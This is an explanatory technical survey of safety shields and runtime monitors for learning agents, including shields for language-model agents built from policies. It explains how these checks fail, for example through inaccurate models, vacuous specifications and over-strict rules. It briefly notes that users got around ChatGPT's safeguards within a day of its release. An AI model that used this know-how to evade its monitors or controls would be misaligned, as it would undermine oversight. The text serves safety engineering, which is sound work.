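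Point estimates are dangerous because a shield that uses them selects the actions whose risk the data happen to understate, so the errors don't average out. Suppose 20 actions each have a 10 percent chance of causing a crash, and engineers try each one ten times. The chance that an action causes no crash in its ten tries is $0.9^{10} \approx 35$ percent, so about seven of the actions will appear to have no risk, and the shield will permit only those seven. An interval shield would assign each of the seven a risk of up to 41 percent, at 99 percent confidence for each interval.

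The experiments are stronger evidence that point estimates fail than that the intervals are safe. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the results average three random seeds. A shield that allows a violation in 5 percent of episodes would complete 15 episodes without one 46 percent of the time, so 15 episodes can't confirm a limit of 1 percent. The soundness theorem is the evidence that the interval shields meet their limits.

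The samples also came from a simulator, which lets engineers place the agent in any state and test any action as often as needed. They would have to fly a real drone towards a building thousands of times to measure the probability of a collision. If they use a simulator instead, the 95 percent confidence refers to the simulator, and they still have to compare the simulator with the drone.

### Learning the model while the agent runs

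Another option is to let the agent collect the data as it learns its task. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* starts with a one-state model and a shield that permits every action. After a fixed number of episodes, a program builds a new model from the safety-relevant observations in all recorded runs and computes a new shield from that model.

To build the model, the program first arranges the recorded runs in a tree, in which runs with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what happened after them. This turns the tree into a model with loops, which can predict runs that nobody has recorded. The method doesn't need a list of possible transitions, but it can merge states that differ. For example, if the agent has crossed an icy cell only twice and didn't slip either time, the test will find no significant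 difference between that cell and dry ground.

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, the agent explored slippery gridworlds. The first shield could not prevent any violations, but later shields prevented many. According to the paper, no method can rule out violations during exploration without some knowledge of the environment.

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn a worst-case model instead of probabilities. In one example, a version of the hot-water tank, the agent starts without knowing how fast water flows in or out. A standard algorithm for learning such models merges two states unless the data contain a counterexample. Early in training there are few counterexamples, so the algorithm often treats safe actions as unsafe and the shield blocks exploration. Waga and colleagues therefore merge states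 only if a long stretch of matching behaviour supports the merge, and their shield permits any action the agent hasn't tried yet.

The shield can block an action that led to a violation before, and sometimes a similar one that the agent has never tried. In the experiments, it clearly reduced the number of undesired events during training. But it permits unknown actions, and a guarantee requires the opposite. An interval shield, for example, treats missing data as possible danger. Permitting unknown actions may be acceptable in a simulator, where a dry tank does no harm.

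Engineers can measure how good a learned model is by testing it on each new batch of runs before adding them to the data. If the model ruled out 40 of the last 10,000 steps that occurred, and rules out only 3 of the next 10,000, it is improving. The count applies only to the current agent's behavior, which may later change.

The shield of Feng and colleagues needs less data because experts write the equations in advance and only a few constants are unknown. If those constants change, the shield can keep an outdated bound, because it replaces a bound only when a new one is tighter. In the earlier example, 25 measurements established that the disturbance $\varphi$ is at most 0.095 m/s². If the brakes then lose 0.5 m/s², a new measurement gives a looser bound of about 0.975 m/s², so the shield keeps the old one. The proof is still valid, but only for a constant $\varphi$. Engineers who expect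 wear have to include it in the model, for example by limiting how fast the brakes can deteriorate. Feng and colleagues use a similar limit for the slope of the track.

### ProSh and the accuracy of its critic

Some recent methods replace the model with a neural network trained during operation. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a shield that limits expected cost, such as the average time a robot spends in a forbidden zone. Its network, the backup critic, estimates the lowest future cost still achievable after each action. If the agent's proposal would exceed its remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimate, with just enough probability to bring the expected cost back within the budget.

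Let $\Delta$ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions, $x_0$ the initial budget and $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for costs. The main theorem guarantees that the expected discounted cost is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the second term is $200\Delta$. An error of 0.05 in the critic could add 10 to the cost, and the paper's experiments use limits of only 5 and 10. (A later theorem multiplies the second term by $\gamma_c$, which makes little difference here.) The bound also applies only to an average, so it allows rare episodes with very high costs.

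Engineers can't measure $\Delta$ directly, because it compares the critic with the unknown optimum in every state, including unvisited states. The paper lists conditions under which $\Delta$ shrinks to zero, such as a finite table of states with enough exploration, or a very large network that stays close to its initial values while its training error vanishes. Engineers can't use these conditions to determine how large $\Delta$ is at a given point in training.

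Engineers can partly check the critic's estimate by starting the system in a chosen state, executing one action, following the backup policy from then on, and comparing the average cost with the estimate. If the measured cost is higher, the shield relies on a recovery that the backup policy can't achieve. This test finds dangerous errors in the states it samples but does not bound errors in other states.

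The experiments used six simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout training in the two running tasks. In the two circling tasks, it did so only after some initial steps, as one would expect from a critic that has just started to learn. In the two goal-reaching tasks, it was safer than most competing methods but did not reliably stay within the limit.

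### RECREG and the accuracy of its model

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) limits the probability of a violation instead of an expected cost. It trains a backup policy solely to avoid violations. At step $t$, the shield permits the agent's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a limit $\varepsilon_t$. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The limits for all steps add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

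A theorem in the paper states that the total risk then stays within $\varepsilon$ if the backup policy's risk is below $\varepsilon$ at the start. As printed, this is too strong. A counterexample has $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a limit of 0.05 for each of two steps. In the first state, every action causes a crash with probability 0.09, so the shield rejects the agent's choice and the backup policy takes the same risk. In the second state, the backup policy has no risk, but the agent chooses an action with a risk of 0.04, which the shield permits. The total risk is $0.09 + 0.91 \cdot 0.04 \approx 0.126$, which exceeds $\varepsilon$. The limits cover only the risk the agent adds, so a valid bound must also include the backup policy's own risk from the start.

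The shield also needs accurate risk estimates. In one mode, RECREG estimates the transition probabilities from counts and computes risks over $H$ steps. An error in one step can change the computed risk by at most the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of next states. These errors add up over $H$ steps, so to keep the error in the risk below $\varepsilon'$, every distribution must be accurate to within $\varepsilon'/H$. For example, a risk error below 0.01 over 20 steps requires each distribution to be accurate to within 0.0005.

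Goodall and Belardinelli show that this accuracy takes on the order of

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S|\,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

visits to every pair of state and action, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. For a gridworld with 225 states and five actions, and $\delta = 0.01$, the expression comes to about ten billion visits per pair. Knowing that each action has only a few possible outcomes would reduce this greatly, but the calculation shows how far a formal guarantee can be from the amount of data in an ordinary experiment.

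The second condition is that any action that is too risky in the long run must already exceed its limit within $H$ steps. With a known model, engineers can compute whether this holds. Without one, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest raising $H$ until the agent reaches the desired level of safety, so engineers learn from violations whether $H$ was too small. In the Atari game Bowling, $H$ would have to cover hundreds of frames.

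For video games and robots with camera images, RECREG uses the world model of the learning system DreamerV3. RECREG's guarantee holds only if this model is calibrated. Engineers can test whether it is calibrated on average. Among 10,000 actions with a predicted risk of 1 percent, about 100 should lead to a violation within $H$ steps if the backup policy takes over afterwards. But the model can pass this test while underestimating the risk in one rare situation and overestimating it elsewhere. The data also lack the actions that the shield blocked, unless engineers deliberately execute some of them.

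In small tasks with a finite table of states, both learning modes almost always reached the required safety, and fell short mainly in the larger of these tasks. These figures cover the last 100 training episodes, so they are little evidence of safety in the early phase, when the estimates were worst. In the submarine game Seaquest, RECREG had a low violation rate and earned higher rewards than the comparison methods.

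### Sensor error and delay

All these methods assume that the shield receives the correct state. If a sensor has a known maximum error, the shield can treat each reading as a set of possible states and permit an action only if it is safe in all of them. If the tank's gauge can be off by up to 2 litres either way, the shield lets the valve close only at readings of 6 or more, instead of 4 or more, and open only at readings of 91 or less, instead of 93 or less.

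The claimed maximum error also needs evidence. Engineers can compare the gauge with a measuring stick at several levels, and repeat this after a few months because gauges drift. A camera that detects pedestrians may have no useful maximum error, only a rate of missed detections. Multiplying the rates for successive images is unsafe, because a camera that misses a pedestrian against a dark wall in one image will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next.

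A delayed reading can also correspond to several current states. Suppose every reading reaches the shield one second late. If the valve was closed during that second, the level may have fallen by one band, and if it was open, the level may have risen by up to two. The shield can therefore keep the valve closed only at readings of 3 or more, instead of 2, and keep it open only at 95 or less, instead of 97. The thresholds for closing an open valve and opening a closed one stay at 4 and 93, since the level can't have fallen while the valve was open or risen while it was closed. Setting thresholds this way requires a reliable upper limit on the delay, which engineers have to measure when the processor and the network are busy.

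### Shields for partly hidden states

Often the sensors leave out part of the state altogether. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues handle this with a belief support, the set of all states the environment could be in, given everything the agent has done and observed. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the shield updates the set $B$ to

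$$B' = \{\, s' : s' \text{ can follow some } s \in B \text{ after } a, \text{ and } z \text{ is possible in } s' \,\}.$$

The shield permits an action only if the agent can still avoid all violations from every set of possible states that could result. In the Evade task, the agent has to reach an exit before a faster robot catches it, but sees only two cells in each direction. When the robot could be in many places, the shield blocks the moves towards the exit. The agent can then use its turn to scan the whole grid, which shrinks the set of possible states and may make those moves permissible again.

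The update uses no probabilities, so the shield needs only the model's graph. If the specification only forbids certain states, the model may contain transitions that don't exist in reality, but it must include every transition that does. One sentence in the paper reverses this, though the formal definition is correct. If the agent must also reach a goal, the graph has to be exact, because an invented transition may appear to offer a way out of a dead end.

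The theorems allow the model's transition probabilities to differ from the real ones, but they assume that its observations are the same. If a gauge with a stated error of up to 2 litres is wrong by 3 even once, the update removes the true level from the set of possible levels. The shield then allows actions that are safe at the remaining levels, even if they are unsafe at the true one.

Across six simulated tasks, agents without a shield committed an average of 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 after it, while shielded agents committed none. Giving an agent the belief support without the shield did not make it safe. This test is also circular, because the simulator used the same graph and observations as the shield.

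### Noticing that the model has failed

A conformance test can continue while the system runs, as the model monitor for the train does. If states are hidden, the monitor raises an alarm when the belief support becomes empty, meaning that no modelled state is consistent with the observations. Neither check detects a gauge that always reads 2 litres low.

To check a probability, the monitor has to collect evidence over many steps. Suppose the model assumes that wind pushes the drone off course in at most 5 percent of steps, and engineers want to know if the rate has risen to 10 percent. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each step, it multiplies the score by the probability of the result at a 10 percent rate divided by its probability at a 5 percent rate. A push multiplies the score by $0.10/0.05 = 2$, and a step without one multiplies it by $0.90/0.95 \approx 0.947$. If the model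 is right, the score has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, so the monitor can raise the alarm at that score.

The alarm takes about 330 steps to go off if the wind actually pushes the drone off course 10 percent of the time, and about 22 steps if it does so half the time. The drone may crash before the alarm goes off, so the monitor can't replace a margin in the model.

The monitor is slow to detect wind that starts after a long calm period, because the score shrinks towards zero during the calm. After 10,000 normal steps, the score would take about 8,000 windy ones to recover. Engineers can prevent this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The monitor then reacts quickly whenever the weather changes, but it will eventually raise false alarms, on average at most one per 1,000 steps.

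### What a shield can do after the alarm

Once the environment model has failed, the shield's permitted actions are no longer proven safe. The system then needs a fallback whose safety doesn't depend on the false assumption. For example, a drone whose wind model has failed may still be able to land.

The train with worn brakes had no such fallback, because it was already braking fully when the alarm came. It was then moving at 19 m/s with 100.5 metres left, so a separate emergency brake would have stopped it in time if both brakes together delivered at least about $19^2/(2 \cdot 100.5) \approx 1.8$ m/s². Engineers can do this calculation in advance for each assumption they doubt, to find how much reserve the fallback needs and how quickly the alarm has to come.

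Without a reserve, the shield can break a less important rule to protect a more important one. In the tank with the second shower, breaking the three-second rule when 2.5 litres are left keeps the tank from running dry for at least 5 seconds instead of 1.7, which may be enough time to switch off the heater. The designers have to rank the rules beforehand, because the winning region does not distinguish between violations.

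If the system survives, engineers can correct the model and compute a new shield. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* mentions an earlier method that does this at regular intervals, updating the probabilities from observed behaviour but keeping the set of possible transitions fixed. The new shield can guarantee safety only if the system is inside the new winning region when the shield takes over. A train travelling at 20 m/s, 120 metres from the end of its track, with brakes that deliver 1 m/s², is outside that region because it needs 200 metres to stop.

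## Whether the specification says what was intended

Even with a corrected model, a shield protects the tank only against what the specification forbids. Engineers can check a model against measurements, but they can't measure whether the specification matches what people want. A proof can't establish this either, because it takes the specification as given. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes the user as the only oracle for a specification, meaning the only source of correct answers about it.

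Engineers can work out the consequences of a formula, which programs are good at, and then check those consequences with people who know the task.

### Five ways to get a specification wrong

A specification can omit a hazard, as the tank's formula omits the heater that needs 10 litres. People who write specifications seem to omit a lot. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants wrote a specification after seeing example arrangements of objects that followed 12 rules. On average, a participant captured about 3.4 of the rules. Three rules appeared in 80 to 86 percent of the specifications, three in 20 percent, and the other six in less than 10 percent. The rules were the researchers' own, though, so participants may have left some out because they didn't care about them.

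A specification can contain the wrong threshold. German traffic law requires a "large enough" distance to the car ahead, and *SanDRA* (2025) turns this phrase into a formula based on both cars' speeds and braking and the following car's reaction time. If both cars drive at 30 m/s and brake equally well, the required distance is 9 metres for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and 30 metres for one second. The phrase "large enough" doesn't specify which is right. Risk limits are even harder to choose. In a grid world with lava, Pranger and Könighofer found that the limit determined how far the agent stayed from the lava. An owner who can't choose between risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 may well know how much distance a robot should keep.

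A rule can hold in every run and still do nothing, because its condition never occurs. For example, the tank's owners might add "if the overheating alarm sounds, open the valve one second later", or $G(\text{alarm} \to X\,\text{open})$, without anyone connecting the alarm to the observer.

A proposition may not mean what its name suggests. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds shields for language-model agents that call tools, such as a booking system. One travel rule forbids flights on routes under 500 kilometres. If the proposition "distance is small" doesn't record which route it refers to, a single short route causes the shield to block flights on every route.

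A rule can be so strict that the agent can't do its task. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to extract rules from a customer-service policy. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform the login, until the user had logged in.

### Realizability

A specification is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the modelled environment does. Solving the safety game tests this by showing whether the start state lies in the winning region.

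The original tank formula passes the check. Suppose the owners want a steadier level and ask for bands 50 to 55. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres. The agent therefore can't safely open it even at level 50. If the valve never opens, the tank drains, so no controller can meet this request. Bands 50 to 56 would work. The check reveals the conflict, but the owners have to decide whether to widen the range, relax the three-second rule or fit a slower inlet.

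The alarm rule passes only because the alarm is disconnected. Once someone connects it, the alarm may sound just after the valve has closed. The alarm rule then requires the valve to open in the next second, but the three-second rule requires it to stay closed. The agent could avoid this conflict only by never closing the valve, and then the tank could overflow.

Removing a rule never makes a realizable specification unrealizable, so a realizability check can't detect a hazard that the specification omits. It can also miss rules that are too strict. The login rule is realizable because an agent that does nothing never breaks it. Engineers therefore have to add the task as a goal and check whether the agent can still reach it under the shield.

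### Vacuity

A formula can also be true for a trivial reason. *LASA* (2025) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any system where nobody sends requests. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula doesn't change whether the whole formula holds in the system.

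*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses a simpler test, which replaces one basic proposition with "false" and checks whether the formula still holds. In the alarm rule, replacing "open" with "false" leaves $G\,\neg\text{alarm}$, which means the alarm never sounds. With the alarm disconnected, this formula holds in every run, so the rule is vacuous.

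To run the test on the tank's rule about closing the valve, it helps to rewrite the rule without the arrow:

$$G\big(\text{close} \lor X\,\text{open} \lor (XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

| Part replaced with "false" | What the rule then requires | A run the shield allows that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| close | once closed, the valve never opens again | closing for three seconds, then opening |
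| X open | an open valve must be closed two and three seconds later | staying open for four seconds |
| XX close, or XXX close | once open, the valve never closes | closing at level 50 |

Every replacement produces a rule that some permitted run breaks, so no part of this rule is vacuous. By symmetry, the same is true of the rule about opening. The test can't detect vacuity in the two level conditions. Replacing "level < 100" with "false" leaves a formula that no run satisfies, so the test would never flag this condition, even if somebody had entered an inflow of zero and the modelled tank couldn't overflow.

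A vacuous rule isn't always a mistake. A rule about what to do when the tank is empty never applies if another rule keeps the tank from emptying, but the owners may still want the first rule as a backup. The test for vacuity also works on a single recorded run. If the valve never closed during a day's record, that record is no evidence that the shield enforces the closing rule.

### Mutation and coverage

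Engineers can also delete parts of the formula and compute the shield again. Each altered formula is called a mutant.

| Deleted part | Effect on the shield |
|---|---|
| level < 100 | the valve may open at any level |
| XXX close | the valve may reopen after two seconds, and may close at level 3 |
| XX close | none |

The last result follows from the formula, although it looks like a bug. If the valve closed and reopened one second later, the opening rule would require it to be open in the next second, while the rest of the closing rule would require it to be closed. No run can satisfy both, so the deleted part was redundant.

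"XX open" is also redundant in this way, but only if "XX close" is kept. Without both, the formula allows a valve to switch every second forever. The shield still doesn't change, because the remaining rules would force a valve that started switching this way to continue forever, and the modelled inflow could then overfill the tank. For a different tank, the same omission might change the shield. Engineers should therefore compare the formulas as well as the shields.

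Mutants are most useful for testing a set of example runs. Suppose experts have marked twenty runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and the original formula matches all twenty verdicts. If the mutant without "XXX close" also matches them, the examples don't test whether the valve must stay closed for three seconds or two. Adding the run "open, close, close, open" would test this. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which writes security rules for AI agents as logic programs, recommends mutation tests along with scenarios from independent authors, because rules can give consistent answers that are wrong.

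To check coverage, engineers change the system's behaviour and see whether any rule fails. In the tank, changing the level or the valve's timing breaks a rule, but changing the water temperature doesn't, which suggests that a rule about temperature may be missing. A coverage program can only vary what is in the model, so if the model contains no heater, the program can't reveal a missing rule about one.

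### Asking experts about example runs

Even people familiar with formal methods can misjudge a specification when they read it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom had that familiarity. Participants saw a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification in temporal logic, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They chose among three answers and were right 45 percent of the time. They usually recognised valid specifications, but usually missed the flaw when a specification allowed a loss. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored higher, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

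Judging a single run is probably easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which people decided whether a given run satisfied a formula, and found higher accuracy. But those participants had training in temporal logic and only two answers to choose from, which may also explain the difference.

In a trace review, experts don't need to read the formula at all. A program produces runs that the shield permits and situations in which it blocks an action, and displays them in everyday terms. The experts decide what should have happened *before* they learn what the shield does, since people tend to approve what they are shown. Each disagreement then needs an explanation. For the tank, a review might go like this:

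| Run | Shield | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The valve is open, but the level stays at 1 for ten minutes | permits it | the heater burns out |
| The valve switches every three seconds for an hour, and the level moves between 50 and 53 | permits it | 1,200 switches an hour will ruin the valve |
| At level 94, the agent proposes to open the valve | blocks it | opening it for one second would be harmless |
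| The controller restarts one second after closing the valve and opens it | permits it | the valve was closed for only one second |

The second run shows that the three-second rule, which was supposed to limit wear, limits how soon the valve may switch again but not how often it switches in a day. The fourth run is possible because the formula covers only what happens after the controller starts.

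Experts have limited time, so it matters which runs they are asked to judge. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) picks runs that some candidate formulas accept and others reject, so every answer rules out at least one candidate. Because a verdict doesn't show what is wrong with a run, the method also lets users report that something required is missing, such as a robot delivering an object after picking it up. The tool in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) lets people without training in logic search an agent's behaviour for particular situations by filling in menus.

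Reviewers also make mistakes. *Intent Formalization* reports that, in one evaluation, automated tests exposed five faulty specifications or labels that human labellers had missed. All five were copy-paste errors.

### Hazard analysis and incident records

Trace review starts from the formula, so it may miss hazards that involve nothing in the formula. In a hazard analysis, engineers instead list the ways the system could hurt someone or break, with their causes, and then look for the rule that prevents each one.

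The tank's specification has rules against overflow, running dry and valve wear, but none against exposing the heater or letting bacteria grow in lukewarm water. The formula can't express a rule about bacterial growth because it has no proposition for temperature. The engineers can add that proposition or record that a separate thermostat handles the problem. They should also check that each rule prevents a listed hazard, because a rule that doesn't may restrict the agent unnecessarily.

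For a more concrete test, engineers rewrite each accident in the incident records as a run and check whether the specification rejects it. If a neighbour's heater burned out after twenty minutes at level 5, for example, the tank's formula is missing a rule, because it accepts that run. This test misses accidents that have not happened yet or that nobody reported, and a hazard analysis misses whatever its authors did not think of. It helps if people who did not write the specification compile the list of accidents or hazards.

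### What interventions reveal

Once the shield is running, its interventions are further evidence about the specification. If experts review the blocked actions and would have allowed most of them, the specification or the model is too strict. If something goes wrong and the shield did not intervene, a rule may be missing.

Engineers can look for over-strict rules before deployment by applying the shield to old records and noting what it would have refused. Yu and colleagues did this with runs of an unguarded agent, flagging any rule that would have refused at least 90 percent of the calls it applied to in successful runs. One rule reached 95.9 percent during development, but none reached the threshold in the two domains used for the final evaluation. Some refusals in successful runs are correct, because a run counts as successful if the agent completes the task, even if it breaks the policy.

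The record of interventions can't show which input is wrong. Take the entry "level 94, agent proposed to open the valve, shield blocked it". The block was unnecessary if the tank actually holds 105 litres or the valve only needs to keep a setting for two seconds, and in either case the specification is wrong. It was also unnecessary if the inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, in which case the model is wrong. The entry looks the same in all three cases, and also if nothing is wrong, because the shield bases its decision on the reading, its memory and the proposal. Since the shield blocked the action, nobody saw what would have happened. To find any error, engineers have to measure the inflow and ask the owners about the tank and the valve.

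After an accident, the full record of readings and actions is more informative. Engineers can run it through both the specification automaton and the abstraction:

| Recorded run breaks the specification | Recorded run leaves the model | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the model, the sensors, or a late valve |
| yes | no | the shield's computation or its code |
| no | yes or no | a missing or weak rule, or an observer that reported the wrong state |

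The last row still leaves two possibilities, because a gauge that always reads low produces the same kind of record as a missing rule.

### Rules derived from natural language

Language models can now turn written policies into formal rules with little effort, so it is more important to check whether the rules match what people meant. Published evaluations often use another language model to judge this match.

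In *MENTOR*, one model translates the manual into temporal logic, a second writes test runs and labels each as compliant or not, and a third resolves disagreements. The process ends when the rules and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is some evidence that the rules are consistent with the manual, but doesn't prove that they capture every requirement. If the models misread a sentence in the same way, the rules and labels will agree even though both are wrong. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) tests three rules derived from HIPAA, the American health privacy law, on 60 prompts. A language model judges whether each response obeys the rule's description, so the test doesn't measure whether the rule matches the law.

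Yu and colleagues found that 37 percent of the candidate rules from an airline policy and 13 percent of those from a retail policy had structural defects, such as reading an argument that the tool doesn't have. A program can find these defects without information about what anyone intended. They measured compliance against a reference encoding of the policy and found that 66.3 percent of the unguarded airline agent's state-changing calls broke the policy, which the shield reduced to 2.6 percent. But the unguarded figure is 36.8 percent under a more permissive reading of a single clause, about user confirmation, and only the airline can say which reading it meant.

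Human judgement plays a larger part in *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), which translates 108 sections of Virginia's driving law into formulas. Two language models, each used at two settings, propose the formulas. A program finds runs on which the formulas give different results, and a language model judges these runs against the text until the formulas converge. The law is much harder to translate than the usual test sentences. The first proposals all had the same meaning for only 25 percent of the sections, compared with 87 percent for a benchmark of robot instructions.

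For 106 of the resulting formulas, a program produced one of the shortest runs that violate the formula. Two of the paper's authors judged whether each run also violated the law, and a third decided when they disagreed. They found that 89 of the 106 runs (84 percent) did. Some formulas left out the law's distances and speed limits because the vocabulary of 352 propositions had no terms for them. Another formula reduced a section that lists several kinds of aggressive driving to "never drive aggressively".

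Saha and colleagues call this test a necessary condition for correctness. It shows that one thing the formula forbids is really forbidden, so it can expose a rule that is too strict but can miss a prohibition that the formula lacks. One of their showcase formulas lacks such a prohibition. The law requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle and stay there until it has passed. The formula requires the car to stop at the edge of the road *eventually*, and to remain there until the emergency vehicle is no longer approaching. A driver who blocks an ambulance for a mile and parks by the roadside an hour later satisfies the formula, because by then no ambulance is approaching. The shortest violating runs would not reveal this error, since a driver who never pulls over does break the law. Saha and colleagues suggest that future evaluations also show raters runs that the formula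 accepts, and a rater who saw the ambulance run would reject it.

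## Putting the evidence into one safety argument

The engineers of a shielded drone may have a checked certificate, a log of test flights, timing measurements and notes from a hazard analysis. Each supports only one of the five premises behind the shield's guarantee, and whoever approves the drone needs to know how well they support the guarantee together.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. It divides a top claim into smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence, and explains why the smaller claims together imply the larger one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of powerful AI systems should present such a case, because testing can miss failures. They cite ChatGPT, whose safety precautions users got around within a day of its release,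 even though it had been tested for months.

A careful safety case also lists the doubts that could defeat it. Suppose the case claims that the drone's surroundings behave as modelled. A doubt may contradict the claim, for example if conditions on a flight last March fell outside the model. It may challenge the evidence, for example if the logger dropped every tenth reading. It may also challenge the inference from the evidence to the claim, for example if all test flights took place in summer and the drone will fly in winter. This last kind is easy to overlook because the evidence can be accurate. Engineers can answer a doubt with more evidence or narrow the claim until the doubt no longer applies, here by grounding the drone in winter.

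### A case for a delivery drone

Suppose the top claim is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 delivery flights over one mapped town, in wind of up to 10 m/s, will harm people or property. This is an undemanding target, but it keeps the numbers simple. The case has one item of evidence for each premise:

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The shield meets its specification in the model | a verified checker accepted the certificate | the program that built the model dropped some transitions |
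| The wind and the drone behave as the model allows | 3,000 logged flights without a step that the model excludes | a new tower has changed the wind |
| The observer reports the right position | 30,000 flights of other drones with the same receiver, compared with radar | glass facades reflect satellite signals |
| The running code is the proved shield and acts in time | 300,000 flights replayed on the drone's computer, with correct and punctual decisions | the computer slows down when it gets hot |
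| The specification captures what people intended | hazard analysis and expert review of example flights | nobody thought of a package falling on someone |

Only the certificate covers every case in its scope. The logs, comparisons and replays cover only a sample of cases, and the review depends on what its participants thought of.

### Adding up the risks

Let $H$ be the event that a flight causes harm. Let $M$ be the event that something happens during the flight that the model excludes, $O$ that the observer errs by more than the shield allows for, and $L$ that the code acts late or wrongly. Then

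$$\Pr(H) \le \Pr(M) + \Pr(O) + \Pr(L) + \Pr(H \text{ and none of } M, O, L).$$

Every harmful flight belongs to at least one of these four groups, so the sum can overcount but can't miss any. This holds even if the causes are related, for example if strong wind also shakes the camera.

The last term has two parts. The specification may fail within the small risk that the proof allows, or the drone may do harm that the specification doesn't forbid. With the $3/n$ bound for the samples, the figures are:

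| Source of harm | Upper bound per flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails | 0.001 | 3,000 clean flights |
| Observer errs | 0.0001 | 30,000 clean flights |
| Code acts late or wrongly | 0.00001 | 300,000 clean replays |
| Specification fails although all three hold | 0.0000001 | proof |
| Harm that the specification doesn't forbid | 0.0001 | engineers' judgement |
| **Total** | **about 0.00121** | |

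The case misses its target, and improving the proof cannot change that, because the proved risk makes up less than 0.01 percent of the total. Reducing it to zero would leave the total at 0.00121. The model accounts for more than four fifths of the total. Ten times as many clean flights would lower the total to about 0.00031, but the engineers would have to fly 27,000 more.

Adding a fallback may take less work. The sum counts every flight that leaves the model as harmful, but a monitor could detect the departure and land the drone. If landing prevents harm in at least nine out of ten of these flights, the model's term also drops to 0.0001. Engineers can test this by provoking departures, for example with a wind machine in an empty field. If 29 provoked departures all end in a safe landing, the engineers can claim a success rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence, since $0.9^{29}$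 is below 0.05. However, the provoked departures have to resemble real ones, which nobody has observed yet.

Multiplying failure probabilities is riskier than adding them because it relies on the failures being independent. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most $1/n$ and fail independently, both fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$. Two independent position sensors that each fail on 1 flight in 1,000 would fail together on 1 flight in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a glass tower that reflects satellite signals and disrupts the camera's position estimate, they fail together on at least 1 flight in 10,000.

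### Confidence is not a risk per flight

A statistician would object that the bound of 0.001 for the model holds with 95 percent confidence, and that the table's sum leaves out the other 5 percent. That 5 percent is the chance that a test campaign like this one produces a bound that is too low, which would then be too low for every flight. Adding it to the sum as 0.05 wouldn't help, because it isn't the chance that something goes wrong on a flight.

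A probabilistic model can also be wrong without any single step contradicting it. If gusts push the drone off course in 10 percent of steps instead of the modelled 5 percent, each gust is consistent with the model, but every flight is more dangerous than the proof assumes. $\Pr(M)$ can therefore cover only steps that the model rules out, and the confidence has to account for doubts about the probabilities.

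The objection is correct, but the sum is still valid if engineers keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart. The drone's case now contains five statistical claims: the bounds for the model, the observer and the code, the success rate of the emergency landing, and the intervals for the wind probabilities used in the proof. If each claim has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, all five hold with at least 95 percent confidence. This stricter limit raises the bound for $n$ clean runs from $3/n$ to about $4.6/n$, and the number of successful landing tests needed from 29 to 44.

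| Source of harm | Upper bound per flight |
|---|---|
| Model fails and the landing does too | 0.000154 |
| Observer errs | 0.000154 |
| Code acts late or wrongly | 0.000015 |
| Specification fails although all three hold | 0.0000001 |
| Harm that the specification doesn't forbid | 0.0001 |
| **Total** | **about 0.00042** |

The engineers can now claim with 95 percent confidence that the risk is at most 0.00042 per flight, provided their judgement about the specification is right. The 95 percent doesn't cover that judgement, because no sample supports it.

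An approval body that wants a single probability has to state what it believed before the tests. If it considered every rate of excluded steps equally likely, 3,000 flights without an excluded step give a probability of $1/3002$ that the next flight contains one. An engineer who trusted the model from the start would get a lower probability from the same flights.

Published claims often blur these distinctions. Dalrymple and colleagues write that an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. If failures are independent, the confidence in that claim is only 63 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take three million miles without intervention. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves caution that people may drive more aggressively around such vehicles once they are used to them.

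### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers have a standard for components that work much like shields. The standard's best-known precursor is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. Simplex pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover. A post-shield with a fixed replacement action, such as braking, does the same for a single decision.

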